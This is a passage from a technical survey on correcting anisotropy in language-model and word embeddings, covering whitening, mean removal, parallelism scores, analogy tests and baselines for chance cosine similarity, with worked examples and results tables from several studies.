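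Whitening multiplies the centred vectors by a matrix $W$ for which $W\Sigma W^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. Afterwards every direction has variance 1, not just every coordinate. To find such a matrix, write $\Sigma=U\Lambda U^{\top}$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds their variances. The two most common choices, named after principal component analysis and zero-phase component analysis, are

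$$W_{\text{PCA}}=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top},\qquad W_{\text{ZCA}}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}=\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

PCA whitening expresses a vector in terms of the data's principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening does the same, then rotates the result back to the original axes, which keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the original ones.

For cosine similarity it makes no difference which one a researcher picks. Kessy and colleagues show that every whitening matrix has the form $W=Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. For two centred vectors,

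$$(Wx)\cdot(Wy)=x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}Q^{\top}Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}y=x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}y.$$

$Q$ cancels, so dot products, lengths and cosines are the same under PCA, ZCA and any other form of whitening. Any difference in cosine scores between these forms must therefore come from numerical error.

### Coordinates and directions

In the first section's example, the vectors are $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. Their coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the first two vectors have a cosine of 0.98. Standardization divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, which turns those two vectors into $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.

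Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns the two vectors into $(6.36,\,7.78)$ and $(7.78,\,6.36)$, still with a cosine of 0.98. But both coordinates now have a variance of 50.5, because the dominant direction runs diagonally between the axes. Standardization therefore divides both coordinates by 7.11, which changes the lengths of the vectors but not the angle between them. Whitening uses the covariance to scale down the diagonal direction itself. The cosine becomes 0 with both PCA whitening, which gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ up to the signs of the components, and ZCA whitening, which gives $(0,\,1.41)$ and $(1.41,\,0)$.

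| Correction | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| None, or centring | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Standardization | 0 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Top component deleted | −1 | −1 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 |

With two coordinates, rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so its values here are crude, but the change of sign shows that it depends on the choice of axes, as standardization does. Whitening and deleting the top component don't depend on the axes, but they give different results for this pair. Deletion leaves only the second coordinate, in which the vectors are opposites, while whitening keeps both coordinates and weights them equally.

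Standardization should therefore work well when single coordinates hold most of the variance, as in GPT-2. It should do less for a model like Mistral-7B, whose top component combines several coordinates.

### Agreement with human similarity ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four of these corrections against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. The raters had seen the words without context, so Timkey and van Schijndel gave each word a single vector by averaging its contextual embeddings over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then correlated the pairs' cosine similarities with the ratings at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

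Standardization worked best, improving the correlation everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation improved it in every layer of every model, but often by less. Centring alone helped considerably in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates with large variances still determine the cosines.

Deleting the top seven components worked well in general, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, deleting only one component worked better. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of deleted components helped much, which is surprising because the top components should contain the rogue coordinates. The printed version of the algorithm could explain this. If a top component coincides with a rogue coordinate, that version sets the coordinate to minus its mean in every vector, and this mean is large for GPT-2's rogue coordinates. Timkey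 and van Schijndel describe this step only in words, so it's unclear which version they used.

Earlier studies had found that the last layers of these models hardly agree with human ratings, and researchers took this to mean that late layers specialize in predicting words and represent general meaning less well. After correction, the late layers agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better, so most of the apparent decline came from the measure. However, averaging hundreds of occurrences removes much of what context adds to a word's vector, so the result shows only that late layers preserve word meaning on average. A single occurrence in a late layer could still be a poorer guide to the word's meaning than one in a middle layer.

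### Which vectors define the mean

The mean and covariance also depend on the reference sample. For static embeddings, the obvious choice is to average over the vocabulary, with every word counted once. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, argue that this gives rare words far too much influence. "The" makes up about 6% of English text, while "isotropy" is about one word in 29 million, yet both count equally in such an average. They propose to weight each word's vector $w$ by its frequency $p(w)$:

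$$\mu=\sum_w p(w)\,w,\qquad \Sigma=\sum_w p(w)\,(w-\mu)(w-\mu)^{\top}.$$

A small example shows how much the choice of mean can affect cosine similarity. Suppose "the" has the vector $(4,0)$ and makes up 90% of a text, and two rare words with the vectors $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ make up 5% each. The unweighted mean is $(1.33,\,0)$ and the frequency-weighted mean is $(3.6,\,0)$. The cosine between the two rare words is −1 without centring, 0.28 after subtracting the unweighted mean and 0.86 after subtracting the weighted one. The weighted mean is close to the vector for "the", and both rare words lie in nearly the same direction from it.

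Yokoi and colleagues built sentence vectors from word vectors and compared their similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100.

| Treatment | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centring, unweighted | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centring, weighted | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Top components deleted | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Whitening, unweighted | 52.2 | 56.0 |
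| Whitening, weighted | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Whitening improves word2vec's score by nearly ten points when it is weighted by word frequency, but barely matters otherwise. Some of this gain may come from changes in the lengths of the word vectors rather than the angles between them. Frequent words lie close to the weighted mean, so subtracting it makes their vectors short. In the example, "the" has a length of 0.4 afterwards, compared with 3.7 for the rare words. If a sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, words like "the" then hardly count, and the result depends mostly on the informative words. Yokoi and colleagues name this emphasis on rare words as one reason for the improvement.

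For contextual embeddings, a sample of running text contains words in proportion to their frequency, so an ordinary average over tokens is already weighted by frequency. The problem of unweighted averaging returns when researchers study a model's input or unembedding table, which has one row per vocabulary token, or when they sample the same number of occurrences of every word.

The topic of the reference texts matters too. Yokoi and colleagues got better scores when they took word frequencies from the test sentences. Mu and Viswanath discuss an earlier method that computes the top component from the test sentences, and note that for a set of headlines, this component may represent what news articles have in common. Removing it may help to tell headlines apart, but could also remove the information a researcher needs to test whether a model separates news from other text.

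### Subtracting the mean or projecting it out

Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compared two ways of removing the mean in models that turn sentences into vectors of length 1. They estimated the mean from 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences, and found that it hardly depends on the language or the prompt. With $\hat\mu=\mu/\lVert\mu\rVert$ for its direction, the two corrections are

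$$e'=e-\mu\qquad\text{and}\qquad e'=e-(e\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu,$$

each followed by rescaling to length 1. Subtraction keeps a sentence's deviation from the mean along $\hat\mu$, while projection deletes everything along $\hat\mu$.

Ren and colleagues expected projection to do better than subtraction because it depends only on the mean's direction. If the estimated mean is 10% too long, subtraction leaves $-0.1\mu$ in every vector, but projection is unaffected. Sampling error can hardly explain projection's advantage, because for vectors of length 1, the error in a mean of 100,000 independent sentences has a typical length of at most $1/\sqrt{100{,}000}\approx0.003$. A difference between Wikipedia and the test texts could produce a much larger error, and projection may also help by removing variation along $\hat\mu$.

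Ren and colleagues tested 38 models, each on more than 600 tasks from a large multilingual benchmark. Projection clearly improved classification in 29 models (a paired $t$ statistic above 2) and clearly worsened it in none. It beat subtraction in 23 models on classification and in 35 on retrieval (finding the texts that match a query). Models with a longer mean gained more on classification, with a correlation of 0.72. But most of the models they added after seeing early results had long means, so the 29 out of 38 doesn't show how often projection would help embedding models in general.

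They also compared nine treatments on five of the models. The table gives the change in the average score, in percentage points, for four of them.

| Model | Length of mean | Subtraction | Projection | Top component deleted | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
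| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

The gains are small even for e5-large-instruct, whose random pairs have an average cosine of $0.85^2=0.72$. A high average cosine therefore does less harm in these models than one might expect. Developers train them to give similar texts higher cosines than dissimilar ones, and a mean can raise all cosines without changing this order.

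Ren and colleagues report that deleting the top component works about as well as projection, even though the top component and the mean have a cosine below 0.1 in three of the five models. They find this notable, but their version of component deletion centres the vectors first, so both treatments remove the mean. Subtracting the mean alone gives nearly the same result in most of the models.

Centring without rescaling changed the scores by at most 0.14 points, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that centring alone is not enough. However, cosine ignores length, so centring gives the same cosines with or without rescaling. In e5-large-instruct, centring raised the score by 0.07 points without rescaling and by 0.59 with it. This difference must come from tasks in which length matters, such as those with a trained classifier.

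### Whitening before classification

Whitening lowered the scores of all five models. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) found the same for classification in eight models. It compared simple classifiers trained with and without whitening on seven datasets, including film reviews labelled positive or negative. Average accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points in the four models with 768 coordinates, by 7 points in an OpenAI model with 1,536, and by 14 to 15 points in three Llama models with 4,096. Accuracy rose in only one of the 56 comparisons, by 0.14 points.

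The loss must come from how the classifier learns, because whitening doesn't destroy anything that a linear classifier could use. Such a classifier computes a score $v\cdot x$ with trained weights $v$. On whitened vectors the score is $v\cdot Wx=(W^{\top}v)\cdot x$, so every classifier on the whitened vectors has a counterpart on the centred vectors with the same scores, and the reverse holds if $W$ has an inverse.

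Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, explain how whitening can make a classifier generalize worse. In a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, the weight along a principal component with variance $\lambda$ covers a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the distance to its final value by time $t$. At $t=0.02$, the weight on a component with variance 100 has covered 86% of that distance, and the weight on a component with variance 1 only 2%. Training usually stops when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves. If the large components contain the signal and the small ones mostly noise, the classifier will have learned the signal and little of the noise by then. Whitening makes all variances equal, so the classifier learns signal and noise at the same speed.

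The problem gets worse when there are few texts for the number of coordinates. Wadia and colleagues prove that for a large class of models, training depends on the inputs only through the matrix of their pairwise dot products. If there are no more texts than coordinates, whitening generally turns this matrix into the identity matrix, whatever the texts are. If the researcher also centres the vectors, every pair of the $n$ texts has a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$. For example, if two nearly identical sentences about cats and one about taxes have vectors with 1,000 coordinates, centring and whitening using only these three sentences gives all three pairs a cosine of −0.5.

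The Llama results in Forooghi and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well:

| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy | Accuracy after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 10,664 | 87.1% | 75.9% |
| MPQA (opinions) | 10,608 | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 10,002 | 96.6% | 86.7% |
| SST-F (five-level sentiment) | 8,544 | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| TREC (question types) | 5,956 | 90.3% | 60.8% |
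| CR (product reviews) | 3,777 | 90.4% | 60.8% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,513 | 72.0% | 66.8% |

The two largest drops in accuracy, of about 30 points, are on datasets with fewer than 6,000 texts, and CR has fewer texts than Llama has coordinates. Accuracy fell less on MRPC, which is also small, but it had little room to fall there. About two thirds of MRPC's sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that always predicts "paraphrase" would get roughly 67%.

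On sentence similarity, where cosine is used directly without a trained classifier, whitening improved BERT and Llama but not the models fine-tuned to produce sentence embeddings. It also made the OpenAI model worse. Forooghi and colleagues suspect that whitening helps only before such fine-tuning. This is plausible, because fine-tuning on similarity already shapes the variances to suit cosine, and whitening undoes that. Whitening raised Llama 2's IsoScore from near 0 to almost 1, but this isn't evidence of better embeddings, since whitening equalizes variances by construction.

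### Too few samples and the ridge

Whitening vectors with $d$ coordinates requires estimating $d$ variances and all the correlations between coordinates. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimated variances of the principal components range from about 0.09 to 2.9 even with twice as many samples as coordinates. Whitening then stretches some directions and shrinks others purely by chance.

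With $n\le d$ samples, the centred vectors span at most $n-1$ directions. All other directions have an estimated variance of zero, and whitening would have to divide by it. The usual solution is a ridge, a small constant $\varepsilon$ added to every variance. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a study of code search, calls the resulting method Soft-ZCA and uses $\varepsilon$ to control the strength of whitening:

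$$W=U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}.$$

A direction with estimated variance $\lambda$ then has weight $1/(\lambda+\varepsilon)$ in the dot product. A very large ridge $\varepsilon$ gives all directions nearly the same weight, which approximately restores the ordinary cosine of the centred vectors. With a small ridge, the unsampled directions get weight $1/\varepsilon$, more than any sampled direction.

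Suppose two concept directions of length 1 have 99% of their squared length along a sampled direction with variance 1, where they agree. The remaining 1% lies along an unsampled direction, where they are opposite. Their ordinary cosine is 0.98. Their whitened cosine depends almost entirely on the ridge:

| Ridge | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | −0.82 |

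A researcher could report that the two concepts are aligned, independent or opposed just by choosing a different ridge. The result depends on the ratio of the ridge to the sampled variance. If that variance were 0.001 instead of 1, a ridge of 0.001 would give 0.96.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitening with few samples. They studied why two Qwen2.5 models comply with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on harmless reasoning texts. In each layer they computed a safety direction, the average difference between the model's states after a refusal and after a compliant answer, and a reasoning direction, the average difference between correct and incorrect solutions. They then measured the whitened cosine of the two directions $r$ and $s$:

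$$\cos_w(r,s)=\frac{r^{\top}\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}s}{\sqrt{(r^{\top}\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}r)(s^{\top}\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}s)}},\qquad \Sigma_\varepsilon=\Sigma+0.001\,I.$$

It was negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 onward in the larger one, where it reached −0.75. Zhu and colleagues conclude that better reasoning moves the model's states away from safe behaviour.

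They estimated $\Sigma$ from 600 states, one for each of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The states have 2,048 coordinates in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one, but they vary along at most 599 directions. At least 71% of the directions in the smaller model and 83% in the larger one therefore have no estimated variance, and their weight comes entirely from the ridge.

Whether 0.001 is a small ridge depends on the scale of the states. A variance of 0.001 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03. In layers 15 to 19 of the larger model, fine-tuning moved the states by about 7 units on average along the safety direction alone, so typical differences between states are probably far larger than 0.03. Zhu and colleagues report that the largest variance in $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ is less than 400,000 times the smallest. Since the smallest is 0.001, the largest is below 400.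 A sampled direction with variance 1 has about a thousandth of the weight of an unsampled one, and a direction with variance 100 has about a hundred-thousandth. The variances of the weaker sampled directions are harder to guess, especially in early layers, where states tend to be smaller.

The whitened cosine may therefore mostly compare the parts of the two directions that lie outside the span of the 600 sampled states. Those parts could well be large, because Zhu and colleagues computed both directions at the ends of complete answers but estimated the covariance from prompts without answers. In that case, whitening is much like deleting 599 components and taking an ordinary cosine of what remains. Whitening can't correct for anisotropy in the unsampled directions, because the sample contains no information about their variances.

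The negative cosines may still be right. Zhu and colleagues could test this by estimating the covariance from tens of thousands of states, taken at the ends of answers as well as prompts, and repeating the calculation with several ridges. Setting the ridge as a fixed fraction of the average variance, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$, would also help, because states usually grow from layer to layer and a constant ridge then whitens some layers more strongly than others. The same ridge of 0.001 would whiten the sentence embeddings in Ren and colleagues much less, leaving most directions almost unchanged. The vectors of e5-large-instruct have length 1 and 1,024 coordinates, so their average variance is only about $(1-0.85^2)/1{,}024=0.0003$, less than a third of the ridge.

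## What subtraction cancels in offsets and parallelism scores

Subtracting one representation from another cancels their common mean, but a dimension with large variance can still dominate the offset. It can therefore affect any measure that compares the directions of offsets.

### The parallelism score

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, introduced the parallelism score to study the brains of monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to either hold or release a button. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. This gave eight conditions, four images in each of two contexts. The researchers wanted to know whether the difference between the contexts had a consistent direction in the activity of several hundred neurons. They computed the score as follows:

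1. Average the activity of each neuron in each condition, which gives one vector per condition.
2. Split the eight conditions into two groups of four, for example by context.
3. Pair each condition in one group with a condition in the other, and scale the four offsets to length 1. Call them $v_1,\dots,v_4$.
4. Average the cosines of the six pairs of offsets.
5. Repeat this for all 24 possible pairings $P$ and keep the highest average:

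$$\text{PS}=\max_P\ \frac16\sum_{i<j}v_i\cdot v_j.$$

The last step avoids assuming which conditions correspond to each other. Before scaling, the offsets $o_i$ of any pairing satisfy

$$\sum_{i\neq j}o_i\cdot o_j=\Big\lVert\sum_i o_i\Big\rVert^2-\sum_i\lVert o_i\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every pairing, because the offsets add up to the sum of one group minus the sum of the other. So the best pairing is roughly the one with the shortest offsets. Taking the maximum over pairings also gives random data a score above zero, so Bernardi and colleagues applied the same procedure to 1,000 shuffled versions of the data to get a null baseline.

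Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. In two prefrontal areas, the splits by the context, action and reward of the previous trial had the three highest parallelism scores just before the monkeys reacted to a new image. In the hippocampus, the score for action was no different from chance even though a classifier could decode the action from the neurons, so parallelism is a stricter requirement than decodability. In a small artificial network trained to tell whether a digit is odd and whether it is above 4, those two splits had the highest scores.

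Bernardi and colleagues standardized each neuron's activity before computing the score, so that no neuron could dominate it through scale alone. If a researcher applies the score to a language model's raw vectors, a dimension with a large scale can dominate. To estimate chance scores, Bernardi and colleagues shuffled the condition labels separately for each neuron, which destroys the correlations between neurons and spreads the variance evenly. If real activity varies mostly along a few directions, chance scores can vary more than they do in the shuffled data.

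### The mean comes back in analogy queries

The analogy search from the first section is less well protected than the parallelism score. To complete "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to ...", it looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $a^*-a+b$. Two vectors enter with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so one copy of the common mean $\mu$ remains (a prime marks a centred vector):

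$$a^*-a+b=\mu+(a^{*\prime}-a'+b').$$

The candidate words also contain $\mu$, and a large shared component makes cosine rank them by distance from the query instead of angle. Suppose $a$, $a^*$ and $b$ are $(1,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,0)$ after centring, so the query is $(2,2)$. A word at $(4,4)$ has a cosine of 1 with the query, and a word at $(2,1)$ has a cosine of 0.95. If every word also has a third coordinate of 10, the cosines become 0.97 and 0.995, and the second word ranks first. Centring can therefore change the answers to analogy questions even though it doesn't change any offsets.

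In word2vec the average cosine is only 0.13, so this effect should be small there. The neighbourhood of $b$ matters more. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested word2vec vectors on the 14 categories of questions by Mikolov and colleagues. When the search could return any word, it returned $b$ itself in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in 5%. Linzen then excluded the three words in the question, as is usual, and compared the full query with two simpler ones. One just returns the nearest neighbour of $b$, and the other returns the word nearest to $a^*+b$. The three sets of vectors differ in how many words on each side counted as context during training:

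| Context words on each side | Full query | Nearest to $b$ | Nearest to $a^*+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 31% |
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 32% |

The vectors with the lowest accuracy provide the most evidence for consistent offsets, because the simpler queries explain the smallest part of their accuracy. The results vary widely by category. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of $b$ was the right answer 70% of the time with the five-word vectors. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which gives $b-(a^*-a)$, produced the right plural 45% of the time.

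Linzen also reversed the questions, which uses the same offsets with the opposite sign. If accuracy depended only on consistent offsets, reversal would not change it. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, but it fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states. The last drop is partly unavoidable, since a state has many cities. Across categories, however, the changes correlated at 0.72 with changes in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method, which doesn't use an offset.

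Why does the search usually return $b$? The first section suggested that offsets may be short. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, rule this out for word2vec, whose offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The offsets just aren't parallel enough. Let $o_a=a^*-a$ and $o_b=b^*-b$, and suppose all word vectors have length 1. The query is closer to the right answer $b^*$ than to $b$ only if

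$$(b+o_a)\cdot(b^*-b)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad o_a\cdot o_b>1-b\cdot b^*=\tfrac12\lVert o_b\rVert^2.$$

Two offsets of the same length must have a cosine above 0.5 to pass the analogy test. Fournier and colleagues found average cosines between 0.03 and 0.30 for four types of relation. A cosine of 0.3 could still be evidence of a consistent direction, but the analogy test can't show whether it is.

### Shuffled pairs as a baseline

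Fournier and colleagues proposed two direct measures. The offset concentration score is the mean cosine between all offsets of a relation. It is calculated like the average in step 4 of the parallelism score, but with the known pairing. The pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine between two true offsets exceeds one between two offsets from shuffled pairs, such as France with Beijing and China with Paris. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

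They applied both to word2vec, using a test set of 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each. The four types of relation were inflection (such as plurals), derivation (forming one word from another), encyclopedic knowledge (such as capitals) and lexical relations (such as synonyms and antonyms). All rows but the last give offset concentration.

| Word pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
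|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Shuffled within a relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| End words from another relation of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| End words from a relation of another type | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Pairing consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

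Pairs of completely random words had an offset concentration of zero. But when Fournier and colleagues paired words from unrelated categories, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs, the offsets were often more parallel than those of true pairs. Two groups of words that occupy different regions are enough to produce parallel offsets.

The reason is that subtraction removes the mean of all words but not the difference between the means of two groups. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the mean start word and the mean end word, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ the total variances of the two groups. Let $C$ be the sum over all coordinates of the covariance between partners, which measures how much of their variation they share. The approximation for average cosine from the section on narrow cones then gives

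$$\text{shuffled}\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+V_A+V_B},\qquad\text{true}\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+V_A+V_B-2C}.$$

The offsets have their own common mean, of length $\delta$. Shuffling the pairs doesn't change this mean, so the shuffled score is the right null baseline for a claim about pairs. True pairs score higher than shuffled ones if partners share content that the subtraction cancels, as "cat" and "cats" do.

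For inflection, the scores of 0.111 and 0.295 imply that $V_A+V_B$ is about $8\delta^2$, of which about $2.4\delta^2$ remains in true offsets. Partners thus share about 70% of their variation around the group means. For encyclopedic relations, the same calculation gives only 17%. These figures are rough because they apply the formula to averages over many relations. Beyond being a country and a capital, France and Paris have much less in common than a noun and its plural. Synonyms and antonyms share about half of their variation, but $\delta$ is tiny, so there is hardly any common direction to detect.

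The analogy test and pairing consistency can rank both relation types and embeddings differently. With word2vec, analogy accuracy is 20% for encyclopedic relations and 16% for derivation, but pairing consistency is higher for derivation. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of facts, has 36% accuracy on inflection questions, compared with 69% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency is 0.924, the highest of the six sets tested.

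### Large variance does not cancel

In word2vec, no coordinate dominates. In a language model with a rogue dimension, an offset can depend almost entirely on how the two items differ in that one coordinate. Take the offsets

$$(r_1,\,3,\,1,\,0)\quad\text{and}\quad(r_2,\,3,\,0,\,1).$$

The first coordinate is the rogue dimension, the second holds the concept, and the last two hold whatever else distinguishes each pair. The table gives the cosine between the two offsets before and after dividing the first coordinate by 20, as standardization would if that coordinate had a standard deviation of 20 and the others had standard deviations of 1.

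| $r_1$ and $r_2$ | Concept value | Raw cosine | Cosine after dividing by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 and 20 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| 20 and −20 | 3 | −0.95 | 0.73 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 20 and −20 | 0 | −0.998 | −0.50 |

If the rogue values agree, the raw cosine is 0.998 with or without the concept. If their signs vary randomly from pair to pair, the raw cosines average 0.02 with the concept and 0 without it, so the concept barely changes the average. After the division, these averages become 0.82 and 0. When the rogue values agree, the cosine without the concept is still 0.50 after the division, because the rogue coordinate counts as much as any other. This matters with four coordinates but much less with thousands.

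Differences in a rogue coordinate could easily have the same sign across pairs. In BERT, some outlier coordinates correlate with word frequency. If the second word of each pair is usually the rarer one, the offsets can be parallel because of frequency alone. Shuffling the pairs would reveal this, since the shuffled offsets would still run from common words to rare ones and have nearly the same mean cosine. Shuffling would not reveal a concept hidden by rogue differences with random signs. Finding one requires standardization, or whitening if the dominant direction is not a single coordinate.

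### How far chance cosines spread

Researchers who have only one cosine, for example between the directions for the same concept in two languages, need to know how far from zero it could be by chance. For independent items $x$ and $y$ from the same layer, the offset $x-y$ has mean zero and covariance matrix $2\Sigma$, and the factor of 2 doesn't change the effective dimension $D$. The result for centred vectors from the section on rogue dimensions therefore holds for offsets without centring. The cosine of two offsets built from four independent items averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt D$. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum machine learning, also argues that $D$ should replace the number of coordinates when random directions have unequal variances.

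If a layer uses 4,096 dimensions equally, the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/64\approx0.016$, and a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero. If the effective dimension is 10, the standard deviation is 0.32, and the same cosine is less than one standard deviation from zero. An effective dimension this low is plausible, since Parupudi's figures for Mistral-7B imply about 16. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that in spaces with many coordinates, cosines cluster so closely around zero that search rankings become unstable, but a low effective dimension prevents this.

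Researchers can find $D$ without the covariance matrix. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* expresses it as the square of the average squared length, divided by the average squared dot product of independent pairs. It is even simpler to draw a few thousand random offsets and measure the spread of their cosines. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* also reports effective rank, a related measure that is more sensitive to directions with small variance. Effective rank is higher than $D$ when many weak directions accompany a few strong ones, so it would usually understate the spread of chance cosines.

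Averaging over many offsets narrows the range of chance results. Fifty independent offsets have 1,225 pairwise cosines, which are uncorrelated if the offsets are random. With an effective dimension of 10, each cosine has a standard deviation of 0.32, and their mean has a standard deviation of $0.32/\sqrt{1225}=0.009$. A mean of 0.3 would be far outside what random pairs produce. But random pairs are a weak null for a whole relation, because the difference between two groups of words can by itself give a mean of 0.1 or 0.2.

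### Directions that share a reference

The calculation above assumes that no item appears in both offsets. Suppose a researcher computes a direction for joy and one for anger by subtracting the same neutral sentence $r$ from one sentence about each emotion. If all three sentences are independent draws with total variance $V$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-r)\cdot(y-r)]=V,\qquad\mathbb{E}\lVert x-r\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert y-r\rVert^2=2V,$$

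so the cosine is about 0.5. Geometrically, three random points in a space with many effective dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle, and its angles are 60 degrees. The researcher could easily mistake this for a shared direction of "emotion". A reference far from the other points pushes the cosine toward 1, and one at their mean gives about 0.

Averaging over more texts doesn't necessarily lower the cosine between two emotion offsets that share a reference. If each emotion vector averages $m$ texts and the reference averages $n$, the expected cosine is $m/(m+n)$ even when the emotional and reference texts don't really differ. With 100 texts in each average, it is still 0.5. Using a separate set of neutral texts for each emotion brings it to 0.

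This may have affected the results for encyclopedic relations in Fournier and colleagues. When they allowed the analogy search to return the words in the question, word2vec's accuracy on these relations rose from 19.8% to 20.3%. Accuracy can rise only if one of the normally excluded words is sometimes the right answer, so some pairs must share a word, as two countries with the same official language would. Offsets that end at the same word have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the start words are random, which fits the unusually high 0.204 for random start words in the table above.

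A similar problem arises in comparing an offset with one of the vectors that produced it. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the vector for a narrow concept, such as dog, has a cosine of 0.72 with the vector for a broader one, such as mammal. The difference between the two is nearly at right angles to the broader vector. If the two vectors had equal length, the cosine between their difference and the broader vector would be $-\sqrt{(1-0.72)/2}=-0.37$, so zero is not a neutral baseline. A right angle means that the broader vector is about 72% as long as the narrower one. Its shorter length could reflect how the model organizes concepts, or it could come from averaging, since the average of more varied vectors is shorter.

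### Whitening can hide a well-separated concept

Whitening scales down directions with large variance, including the direction of a concept if the concept itself causes the variance. Consider two equally large classes of vectors, such as happy and sad texts, whose means are $\Delta$ within-class standard deviations apart. The total variance along the line between them is $1+\Delta^2/4$, where the 1 comes from variation within the classes and the rest from the distance between them. After whitening with the total covariance, the separation is

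$$\Delta_T=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\Delta^2/4}}<2.$$

| Separation in within-class standard deviations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After whitening with the total covariance | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.99 |

So classes that overlap noticeably at a separation of 4 end up almost as far apart as classes at a separation of 20. The cap on this separation is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a class with a share $p$ of the vectors, or 3.3 if $p$ is 10%, so a rare concept can appear better separated than a common one. Standardizing with the total variance has the same effect within each coordinate.

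Total whitening can make parallel offsets look random. Suppose the vectors have 768 coordinates, the separation is 20, and the two members of each pair share no other content. After total whitening, the concept contributes $1.99^2\approx4$ to the squared length of an offset, and the other 767 directions contribute about 2 each. The expected cosine between offsets is then $4/(4+1{,}534)=0.003$, while cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.036. Whitening with the average covariance within the classes instead gives an expected cosine of $400/(400+1{,}534)=0.21$.

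Within-class covariance may therefore be preferable when researchers know the classes, because it still scales down a rogue dimension that varies within the classes but not the difference under study. Some methods have no classes, so it can't replace total covariance everywhere. For example, the causal inner product, which the next section covers, uses the covariance of all unembedding vectors.

### Steering vectors

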